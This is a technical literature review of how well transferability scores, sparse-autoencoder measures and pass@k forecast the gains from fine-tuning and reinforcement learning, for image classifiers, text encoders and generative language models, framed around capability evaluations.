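Researchers have mostly tested transferability scores on image and text classifiers, which take little compute to fine-tune and have the class labels that the formulas need. Early results were promising. In 2021, You and colleagues reported correlations of 0.53 to 1.00 between LogME and fine-tuned performance on six English-language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Later studies have been less favourable, and some help explain why the early correlations were so high.

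### Weighted Kendall's tau

The usual statistic in this field is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to pairs that include a model near the top. Let $r_i$ be the rank of model $i$ after fine-tuning (1 for the best), and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the score puts models $i$ and $j$ in the right order and −1 if it doesn't. Then

$$\tau_w=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac1{r_i}+\frac1{r_j}$$

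With three models, swapping the best two in the ranking gives a weighted tau of 0.18, and swapping the worst two gives 0.55. Ordinary tau is 0.33 in both cases. The weighting makes sense for a developer who only wants the best model.

The weighting also makes it easy to get a decent value by knowing which model is likely to be best. With 11 models, the pairs that include the best one account for 40 per cent of the total weight, so a score that ranked that model first and the other ten at random would average 0.40.

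### The winning score changes with the setup

By 2022, the published comparisons contradicted each other. LEEP had beaten an older score called NCE in two papers and lost to it in a third, while LogME had beaten LEEP in one paper and lost to it in another. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) tested how much such results depend on the experimental setup. They compared 715,000 combinations of the pool of pretrained models, the target dataset and the statistic used to judge the scores.

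The 715,000 experiments overlap heavily, because they all reuse results from only 443 pairs of model and dataset. One scenario used 17 models, each fine-tuned on 16 datasets, and formed thousands of pools of 11 models. Another used 19 models and nine datasets, with pools of 14. Earlier papers still had far less variety. The LogME paper had 19 experiments of this kind, and the LEEP paper had one.

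In the first scenario, the task was segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. The 17 models shared one architecture but were pretrained on different datasets. LogME was the best of five scores in 56 per cent of the experiments, and N-LEEP in 4 per cent. In the other scenario, the task was image classification, and the 19 models had different architectures but the same pretraining data. There N-LEEP was best in 73 per cent of the experiments and LogME in 17 per cent.

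The order of the scores also changed within each scenario. When Agostinelli and colleagues changed only the target dataset, the old and new orders of the five scores had an average tau of just 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. Changing the pool of models affected the order less (0.60 and 0.80). So a developer with a new task can't assume that the score that did best on another task will do best on hers. Which score did best also depended on the statistic used to compare them. In the classification experiments, N-LEEP did best 80 per cent of the time under weighted tau. But LogME did best 53 per cent of the time, and N-LEEP only 30 per cent, when the measure was how close the top-scored model came to the best accuracy available.

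A third scenario is closer to that of a safety evaluator, who has one model and many tasks. Agostinelli and colleagues made 100 tasks from each of four datasets by keeping between 2 and 100 per cent of the classes. They checked whether the scores could predict which tasks a single image model would be most accurate on after fine-tuning. GBC, which measures how much the classes overlap in feature space, reached an average weighted tau of 0.90, but ranking tasks from fewest to most classes reached 0.87. LogME got −0.78, so it ranked the tasks largely in reverse order.

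When every task kept half of the classes, the number of classes could no longer predict performance. GBC's correlation then fell to 0.54 and LogME's rose to 0.46. These figures are probably more accurate measures of how well the scores work. They suggest that the scores contain some information about which tasks a model will do well on, but that most of the earlier high correlation came from the number of classes. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a task with fewer classes isn't always easier, since splitting a many-class problem into yes-or-no questions can create boundaries that are harder to learn.

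### A fixed ranking beats the scores

*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, October 2025) makes a more basic criticism of how these scores are tested. (SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, which covers scores that don't need the pretraining data.) Many of the best-known scores, including LogME, TransRate and the H-score, had been through much the same test, with 11 image models and a handful of datasets. Seven of the 11 models belong to two families, ResNet and DenseNet, and differ mainly in size. The other four are GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and two small networks for phones and similar devices, MobileNet and MNASNet.

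Bigger models of the same family usually do better after fine-tuning, whatever the task. ResNet-152, the largest ResNet in the set, came first on eight of ten datasets, and the two small networks were consistently at the bottom. Singh and colleagues therefore ranked the models in one fixed order for every dataset, by size and alternating between the two families: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. They chose this order without looking at any features or labels, and compared it with six scores. They found the true order by fine-tuning each model, searching over four learning rates and five values of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small.

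The weighted taus were as follows.

| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score | SFDA | TransRate | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
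| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The fixed order does better than every score on every dataset, except that the H-score ties with it on CIFAR-10. The comparison slightly favors the fixed order, because Singh and colleagues chose it after seeing which models tended to do best, but anyone could have guessed most of it from the models' sizes. LogME's weighted tau of 0.57 is weaker evidence that it can forecast the results of fine-tuning than it seems, because on this benchmark knowing which model is bigger gives a better forecast.

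The early text results from You and colleagues have the same weakness. RoBERTa, a widely used text model, came first on all six tasks. Four of the tasks compared RoBERTa with the same three distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The order RoBERTa, distilled RoBERTa, uncased distilled BERT, cased distilled BERT is exactly right for two of these tasks and gets one pair wrong in each of the other two. Singh and colleagues found similarly dominant winners in tests of scores for object detection and for spiking networks, which imitate the way neurons fire.

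They also removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets one after another, leaving seven models. Most scores dropped sharply. All of them ended up below 0.6 on every dataset except Textures and Pets, and each score fell steeply on at least one dataset when a single model was removed. Part of this may be noise, since with seven models an uninformative score would get an ordinary tau of at least 0.33 in either direction more than a third of the time. Still, the result means that the standard benchmark provides very little evidence that the scores can choose between models of similar size, which is the choice a developer with a fixed budget faces.

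Finally, Singh and colleagues tested whether a large difference in score means a large difference in accuracy. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two differences across all pairs of models. If each pair counts in both directions, this equals the ordinary Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies. The correlation was weak for nearly all the scores, with some exceptions, such as SFDA on most of the datasets. On Pets, for example, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 2.5 percentage points or 0.5. A user therefore generally couldn't convert a score into an expected gain in accuracy.

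### When the models are close together

*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, August 2025) tested LogME, the H-score and TransRate on identifying which stage of an operation a video frame shows. Its results show that a score can do well but can also fail quickly. The study used 15 pretrained models for one dataset and 12 of the same models for another. LogME reached a weighted tau of about 0.83 on both. Model size probably explains little of this, since 11 of the 15 models have between 23 and 32 million weights.

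They then removed the three best models from the larger set, and LogME's tau fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Removing the three worst as well lowered it further, to −0.07. On the other dataset, removing only the best model lowered it from 0.83 to 0.36.

This doesn't necessarily mean that LogME is less accurate for the remaining models. Suppose a score equals a model's true fine-tuned accuracy plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the score's Pearson correlation with them will be 0.89. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the correlation will be 0.37, even though the error is the same. The correlation depends on the spread of the models as well as the quality of the score, so a high correlation on a very mixed set is weak evidence that the score can rank similar models.

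The H-score did poorly on the surgical videos, with values from −0.20 to 0.37 depending on the dataset and on how the researchers combined the scores of separate videos. TransRate got about −0.19 on both datasets, which the researchers describe as reversing the true order. But with so few models, an uninformative score would be this far from zero fairly often. TransRate's average of 0.20 on the standard benchmark also suggests that it is closer to useless than to reliably backwards, so flipping its sign would probably not help.

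### The comparison that favoured nearest neighbours

The broadest of the 2025 comparisons is the one by Sorkhei and colleagues, who ran more than 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets to test 23 existing measures against nearest neighbours. They changed the kind of images, the task and the model's architecture, both separately and in combination. Nearest neighbours was the only method with a positive correlation in every individual experiment. It wasn't always the best, though. These are the average weighted taus with final accuracy:

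| What differs between the cases | Nearest neighbours | Best existing measure | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of images and task | 0.60 | 0.67 (GBC) | −0.47 |
| Kind of images only | 0.65 | 0.63 (LogME and H-score) | 0.63 |
| Number of classes only | 0.98 | 0.98 (several) | −0.24 |
| Architecture only | 0.60 | 0.61 (N-LEEP) | 0.37 |

LogME does as well as almost any other score at ranking datasets that share the same 345 categories, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, but it does worse than guessing when the number of classes varies. Nearest neighbours has no such failures, which matters a lot to an evaluator who can't check the forecast because they are trying to avoid fine-tuning.

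The task results need the same caution. When only the number of classes varied, counting them also reached 0.98. When both the images and the task varied, counting classes reached 0.55 and nearest neighbours reached 0.60. A method that runs the model on thousands of examples should probably beat one that needs only the list of labels by more than 0.05.

The architecture results are more encouraging. Sorkhei and colleagues used 11 architectures, mostly one per family and of roughly comparable size, which is close to what Singh, Hess and Vanschoren recommend. Nearest neighbours still averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.31 on aerial photographs to 0.93 on a set of scenes. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect only model size. But the comparison didn't include a fixed ranking of the 11 models, and some of them may be better at everything.

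The method's most striking result was a weighted tau of 0.90 for "relative transfer performance", which measures the benefit of pretraining, not the elicitation gap.

### Medical images and unstable answers

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues removed model size as a factor in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (August 2026). All their candidates were copies of one small network, ResNet-18, that differed only in their pretraining data. One had learned from ordinary photographs, and the others from various kinds of medical image, such as blood cells or chest X-rays. For each of eight medical tasks, they ranked the 12 available candidates with seven scores, then fine-tuned all 12 to get the true order. Agreement between the scores' rankings and the true order was low on every task.

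They also recomputed the scores on random samples of the labelled images, keeping the class proportions the same. The smallest samples had 5 per cent of the images, or only 27 for the breast ultrasound task. Across five such samples, LogME ranked the model trained on blood cells first in four and last in one. LEEP, the most stable score on small datasets, ranked the same model last every time. Safety evaluators often have only a few hundred labelled questions, so this result suggests they should at least recompute a score on several random halves of their data before trusting it.

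The models' rankings after fine-tuning were unstable too. Claßen and colleagues judged the models by accuracy and by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one. A model trained on colon tissue ranked second on the breast task by accuracy but eleventh by AUROC. The model trained on blood cells ranked third, sixth or tenth by AUROC, depending on which images they used for fine-tuning. On the blood-cell classification task, every candidate reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the "true" ranking depended on differences in the third decimal place.

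No score can predict a ranking of models well if repeating the fine-tuning would change the ranking. Claßen and colleagues conclude that the low agreement comes from the medical domain, since it appeared under both accuracy and AUROC. But LogME's success on surgical videos is some evidence against that, and the similarity of the 12 models seems at least as likely a cause. Fine-tuning each model several times would settle the question by showing how well one set of results predicts the next. If two rounds of fine-tuning have an agreement of only 0.5, a forecast that reaches 0.4 is nearly as good as can be expected.

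### Text encoders

Most of the tests on language date from 2020 to 2023 and use encoders, models such as BERT that turn a text into vectors for a classifier and aren't built to write answers. These models are old, so the studies are best read as history, but their disagreements are still instructive.

Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence > Intuition*, tested LogME on seven encoders and ten datasets, with five training runs for each case. Some encoders had learned from general text and others from specialised text, such as medical records or tweets. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained only a new head, using the average of the token vectors, the Pearson correlation between LogME and the results was above 0.8 on eight of the ten datasets. The correlation was generally weaker when they fine-tuned the whole encoder. LogME correlated positively with the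 results in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, input vector and training method.

Bassignana and colleagues also say that choosing the higher-scoring encoder is right 71 per cent of the time. They got this figure by converting a weighted tau of 0.41 into a probability, $(0.41+1)/2$. LogME exceeded that tau in 20 of the 32 combinations, so the figure describes the better cases rather than the average. They also asked 12 language-processing researchers to rank the same encoders. The researchers' rankings were negatively correlated with the results three times as often as LogME's, so LogME was at least better than most expert guesses.

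Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force*, compared 14 methods on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. They used Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. PARC, a score that checks whether examples with different labels also have different features, averaged 0.67. LogME averaged 0.62 and the H-score 0.57. Nearest neighbours averaged only 0.41, despite its good record on images, and TransRate averaged 0.03.

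There were only six encoders, three of them distilled versions of the others, so a fixed ranking of them would probably have done well again. Bai and colleagues call the setting "toy" and note that nobody had yet shown how to apply such scores to text generation.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tried to predict the actual accuracy after fine-tuning. They trained probes for seven simple properties of a sentence, such as its tense or whether its subject is plural, on each of an encoder's 12 layers, which gave 84 probe accuracies per encoder. They then used linear regression on some of these to predict the encoder's fine-tuned accuracy on each of six GLUE tasks. The error was 42 to 81 per cent lower with the best three of the 84 than with three random numbers.

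That is probably too optimistic. Zhu and colleagues found the best three by trying all 95,284 combinations on only 25 models, and they did not run the same search on the random numbers. Only five of the 25 models were original encoders. The researchers made the other 20 by training four of those five on scrambled text for up to 6,000 steps. This damage presumably lowers both the probe accuracies and the fine-tuned results, so almost any measure of it would have predicted the fine-tuned results to some extent.

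They also report results without the search, using all 12 layers for one property at a time. The average error reduction was then 38 to 43 per cent, compared with a regression on 12 random numbers. But that regression, fitted to about 20 models, does much worse on new models than guessing the average accuracy each time. A rough calculation puts its error about 1.7 times as high, so guessing the average would also reduce the error by about 40 per cent. Some individual results were far better. The probe for plural subjects, for example, cut the error by 79 per cent on the task of judging grammar. But on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, most properties reduced it by less than 7 per cent.

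### Why a probe can predict one thing and miss another

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, had already reported a result that seems to contradict this. They kept BERT's first $k$ layers, replaced the rest with random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on three tasks. Repeating this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 showed how much each layer's pretrained weights contributed to the final accuracy. They also trained a probe on each layer of the original model for the same tasks. Probes on the first six layers performed close to chance, but keeping only those layers' pretrained weights greatly improved accuracy after fine-tuning, at least when there were plenty of training examples.

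Fine-tuning starts from a layer's weights and changes them, while a probe only measures what the layer's vectors already contain. The early layers may do processing that later layers need without producing anything a simple classifier can use. Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled BERT's layers before fine-tuning, and the shuffled model did little better on average than a network with random weights. BERT's success therefore depended on how its layers work together, which a probe on a single layer can't measure.

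The conflict with the other studies is smaller than it looks, because the studies compared different things. Tamkin and colleagues compared layers within one model, while Bassignana, Bai and Zhu and their colleagues compared whole models. An encoder with better pretraining can have both better probe results and better fine-tuned results, even if the layer with the best probe result isn't the one that matters most for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also used a regression, fitted to other models' fine-tuned results, to choose and weight the probes, rather than assuming that high probe accuracy is good. They note that the most predictive layers needn't be those with the highest probe accuracy.

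The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Tamkin and colleagues used 500, 5,000 and, for two of the tasks, 50,000 examples. With 500, each layer's contribution followed the probe results much more closely than with the larger sets. They suggest that a small dataset allows only a few useful updates before the network starts to memorise its examples, so the result stays close to the probe's. This fits the results of Bassignana and colleagues, whose forecasts were better for a frozen encoder than for a fully fine-tuned one. If the pattern also holds for larger models, measurements on a frozen model will be most reliable for forecasting what an adversary with a small budget could do, and least reliable for one with a lot of data, who is usually the greater worry.

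### Which forecasts these studies test

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a score can pick the model that will do best after fine-tuning. It often can when the models differ a lot, but then their size or general reputation may be enough to pick the best one. It is much less reliable when the models are similar.

There is much less evidence that the scores can predict which tasks a given model will improve on most. The relevant experiments rank tasks by final accuracy, and the number of classes explains much of the scores' success. A classifier with a new, untrained head performs at about chance level, so its elicitation gap is roughly its final accuracy minus chance, and the model with the highest final accuracy on a task also has the largest gap. A model that writes answers can attempt the task before any fine-tuning and may already do it well, so it can have a high final accuracy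 and a small gap.

Only Zhu and colleagues tried to predict the test accuracy that fine-tuning would produce, and their method first needs fine-tuned results from similar models. None of the studies tested a forecast of the highest accuracy a model could reach. They compared the scores with the results of particular training procedures, such as the best of 20 settings for each model in the fixed-ranking study, and a more skilled team might have gotten better results.

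## Forecasting studies on generative language models

A generative language model can attempt most tasks before fine-tuning, so an evaluator can try to forecast the effect of fine-tuning from the model's outputs. A forecast from its representations is worth making only if it does better than a forecast from its outputs. Very few researchers have tried forecasting from the representations of generative models. The most developed attempt, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses worked examples in the prompt as a substitute for fine-tuning.

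### How the sparse-autoencoder score works

The individual numbers in a model's vectors are hard to interpret, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and uses each of them for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

$$h=\max(0,\;W_e z+b_e),\qquad \hat z=W_d h+b_d$$

Here $z$ is the model's vector at one layer, $h$ is the longer list, and $\hat z$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $z$ from $h$. Training adjusts the matrices to bring $\hat z$ close to $z$, with a penalty on the size of $h$ that pushes most of its entries to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models in the study, $z$ has 3,584 entries and $h$ has 28,672. Each entry of $h$ is an SAE feature and tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as legal vocabulary or a step in an equation.

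The first step is to guess which SAE features fine-tuning would change. Earlier work had found that a model with worked examples in its prompt behaves a lot like a model fine-tuned on such examples. So Zhang and colleagues run questions from the training set through the frozen model twice, once alone and once after two worked examples $C$ from the same set. They keep the 100 features $j$ with the largest average squared change:

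$$\mathbb{E}_x\big(h_j(C,x)-h_j(x)\big)^2$$

To check the prediction, they fine-tuned Qwen on the training set and looked at which features changed most. Of the 100 predicted features, 57 were among the 100 that changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share 0.35 features on average. That baseline is somewhat too low, since many SAE features are rarely active, but 57 is clearly far more than chance would produce. The same procedure on the raw vectors, without the SAE, gave much less overlap.

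The second step measures how much another domain uses the 100 features, which form the set $D$. One version of the score adds up their average activity on the domain's questions $x$. The other adds up how much they change when five worked examples $C'$ from that domain come first:

$$\text{STS}_{\text{act}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j\in D}h_j(x),\qquad \text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j\in D}\big(h_j(C',x)-h_j(x)\big)^2$$

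Suppose maths examples mostly change two features, one for equations and one for units. If these features average 1.2 and 0.9 on engineering questions but 0.1 and 0.2 on law questions, the first version gives engineering a score of 2.1 and law a score of 0.3. It therefore predicts that fine-tuning on maths will change the engineering results more.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long solutions. They then measured the change in their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects. The Pearson correlations between the score and the size of the change were as follows.

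| Version of the score | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the 100 features | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Change with worked examples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With Qwen, the second version also reached 0.77 after fine-tuning on code and 0.71 after fine-tuning on conversations about mental health. Simpler measures did badly. A probe trained on the raw vectors to predict the changes scored 0.03, and the similarity between a subject's representations and those of the maths problems scored 0.11. Comparing the model's representations before and after fine-tuning scored 0.61, but this comparison requires the fine-tuned model.

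### What those correlations are worth

Zhang and colleagues used the score to forecast the side effects of training on maths, namely how it would change performance on law, history and engineering. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on a maths test from 74.7 to 81.3 per cent, but they did not use the score to forecast that rise. An evaluator, however, mostly wants to forecast how much training aimed at a task would improve performance on that task.

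It also forecasts the size of a change but not its direction. Performance fell on nearly every subject after fine-tuning, so in this experiment a high score meant a large loss. Shared features may not lead to gains on other tasks. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one task could make a model worse at another even when the two relied on many of the same internal components.

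Zhang and colleagues calculated their correlations from a small number of subjects, which they chose by outcome. They used "four MMLU-Pro domains with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four subjects or eight. Either way, leaving out the subjects with intermediate shifts raises the correlation. If the shifts were normally distributed and the true correlation over all 14 subjects were 0.6, keeping the four largest and four smallest would raise it to about 0.69, and keeping the two largest and two smallest to about 0.76.

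A more serious problem is engineering, which fell by 9 to 12 points in all three models, far more than most other subjects. Over all the subjects with published figures, a score of 1 for engineering and 0 for everything else correlates with the size of the change at 0.82 for Llama, 0.70 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma. That is about as good as the SAE score, and it can be computed without looking inside a model. Picking engineering does take hindsight, but fine-tuning any one of the three models would have been enough to identify it for the other two. Similarly, on the image benchmarks, a fixed ranking of the models beat every score.

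So the published correlations can't show that the SAE score measures anything specific to the model it is computed from. The overlap of 57 features is better evidence that worked examples contain some information about what fine-tuning will change inside a model. To show that this information helps with forecasting, a study would need to test many more training sets and subjects, with no single subject dominating the result.

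The method did poorly when Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on maths problems. They found little correlation between the score and the changes in other subjects, because the features predicted from the worked examples were the wrong ones. The correlation became strong when they used the features that reinforcement learning had changed, but they identified those features only after training the model.

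Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined those changes directly by applying one SAE to copies of a small Qwen model saved throughout training. The features that grew most concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent. Adding these features' directions to the untrained model's vectors raised it to 19.2 per cent. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. Most of the apparent gap here came from the answer format, which an evaluator could have discovered with a more lenient grader. A further 2,000 training steps did raise accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so training could do more than produce the early layout changes.

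### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, studied the choice between models of the same size, which older benchmarks had mostly left out. They made 50 versions of a model with a billion weights by varying the pretraining data and objective. Some versions were trained to predict the next token, some to fill in missing stretches of text, and some to do a mixture of the two. They fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task and asked which version in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would end up better.

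None of the predictors uses representations. Two are based on perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that occur in a text. The usual kind measures how well the model predicts the next token, and the other measures how well it predicts missing stretches of text. The remaining predictors are few-shot scores, the model's accuracy with one or five worked examples in the prompt and without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each predictor got right.

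| Predictor | Commonsense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Missing-text perplexity | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Few-shot, with documents | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Learned combination | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse here than guessing, which would be right in 50 per cent of pairs. This is probably because the versions trained to fill in missing text were worse at predicting the next token but responded better to fine-tuning. Reversing the perplexity forecast would have been right in about 62 to 67 per cent of pairs, but it would be a poor general rule, because lower perplexity usually goes with better results when models differ in size. Which predictor works depends on how the candidates differ, as it did with the image scores.

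Oddly, the few-shot score on the task itself was a poor predictor for two of the three kinds of task. It was only a little better than a coin toss for commonsense and slightly worse than one for questions from memory. The few-shot score on questions with documents was the best predictor for that task and also did well on the other two. Zeng and colleagues could see this only after fine-tuning all 50 models. Without those results, the obvious choice for an evaluator would have been the few-shot score on the task she cared about.

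The learned combination is a classifier that takes all five predictors for both models in a pair. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 60 per cent of the versions and tested it on pairs drawn from the rest, over 20 random splits. It still erred in about a quarter of pairs. It was near chance on the fifth of pairs whose fine-tuned results were closest, and right about 90 per cent of the time on the fifth whose results were furthest apart. It was reasonably useful for making a shortlist. To be sure of including the best model, a developer would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight.

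Zeng and colleagues ranked the versions by final score, so even a perfect predictor in their setting could fail to rank elicitation gaps. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, for example, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with one billion and four billion weights on the same data, then trained both on competition maths with reinforcement learning. The larger model reached higher final scores, but its gains were no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gains much larger.

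### Two behavioural baselines

A representation score for generative models should at least forecast better than few-shot prompting. This comparison is especially natural for the SAE score, because computing it already requires running the model with worked examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues could have measured how those maths examples changed the model's accuracy in each subject and used that change as the forecast. They compare the SAE score only with other internal measurements, so it isn't known whether the SAE adds anything to checking the model's answers.

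Repeated attempts are the other baseline. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, reinforcement learning might make it solve the problem most of the time. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an evaluator samples $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed, her estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all the problems. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 3 per cent, pass@16 is 44 per cent and pass@32 is 75 per cent.

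This should forecast the results of reinforcement learning because the model needs some successes to learn from. The common algorithm GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight answers per group, about 8 per cent of groups contain a success if the success rate is 1 in 100, and fewer than 0.1 per cent do if it is 1 in 10,000.

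*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this idea on models of up to 85 million weights in an artificial world. Whether training discovered a new action depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with that action, which one can estimate before training. The fitted relationship also predicted the result of a new training setup within the range already tested, but not of one outside that range, such as a new model size.

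The best evidence on ordinary models comes from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), who used more than a million GPU hours for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, varying the data or the amount of training, and then trained the copies on maths with reinforcement learning. The copies' final pass@1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with their pass@1 before reinforcement learning, and of 0.92 to 0.98 with their pass@64 before it.

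This is a much stronger result than any representation score has achieved on generative models, though the task was easier in some ways. Each ranking compared copies of a single model, on maths only, with one main algorithm. Kang and colleagues also left their Qwen3 models out of the main comparison, because these ended up at nearly the same level whatever fine-tuning came first. To predict scores rather than rankings, they had to fit a line using the final results of half the copies. The line worked very well for copies trained on different data. For Mistral copies that differed in the amount of training, it explained only 57 per cent of the variation, with a standard error of 32 points.

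Tool use is closer to what safety evaluators care about. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) forecasts how well a small model will call software tools after a fixed programme of further training. The forecast is a regression on 20 benchmark scores and the gain from allowing 16 attempts instead of one, all measured during pretraining. The developers fitted it on checkpoints from before step 500,000 and found that it tracked the results of later ones. Checkpoints were 50,000 steps apart, so the regression had only about ten examples for 21 inputs. The inputs and the results presumably both rise during pretraining, so a plain trend line might have predicted the later results nearly as well.

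The pass@k forecast fails when answers are easy to guess. On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99 per cent. Evaluators often test dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and pass@k is almost useless for those.

### Is pass@k a ceiling?

Kang and colleagues use pass@k to rank models. A stronger claim is that pass@k shows the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve, so a model that never solves a problem in a few hundred attempts won't learn to solve it through reinforcement learning. If this were right, evaluators would have an upper bound for at least one kind of training, which the transferability scores can't provide.

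*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the main case that reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones. The study compared models before and after this training on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues treat the original model as an upper bound on what the trained model can do.

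Du and colleagues similarly took 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Training can even make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems that the original model solves so rarely that successes seldom occur during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. But those fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may have been a single problem.

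There are also clear counterexamples. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts from 85.7 to 96.3 per cent. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and missed 1 that the earlier version solved. This difference can't be noise, but the earlier version was still slowly catching up as attempts increased, and might have solved some of the 33 with thousands of attempts. The same doubt applies more strongly to *KARL* (2026), where a search agent did better in two attempts after training than in sixteen before, because sixteen attempts is not many.

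Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the limit holds for self-contained maths problems but not for tasks with several steps, where the model has to use one search result to write the next query. On 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts and the original solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak support for a plausible idea.

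A controlled experiment probably explains most of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, where the models already did well. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had started near zero. An evaluator who had measured pass@128 only on the longest problems would have wrongly forecast no gain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar view, that training mainly sharpens a model's existing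 abilities but may unlock more near their limits.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths, but when supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Two teams could therefore start with the same model and disagree about whether reinforcement learning can expand what it is able to solve. Elicitable capability is the best result of any procedure within budget, so the team that found the expansion would have the better estimate of it.

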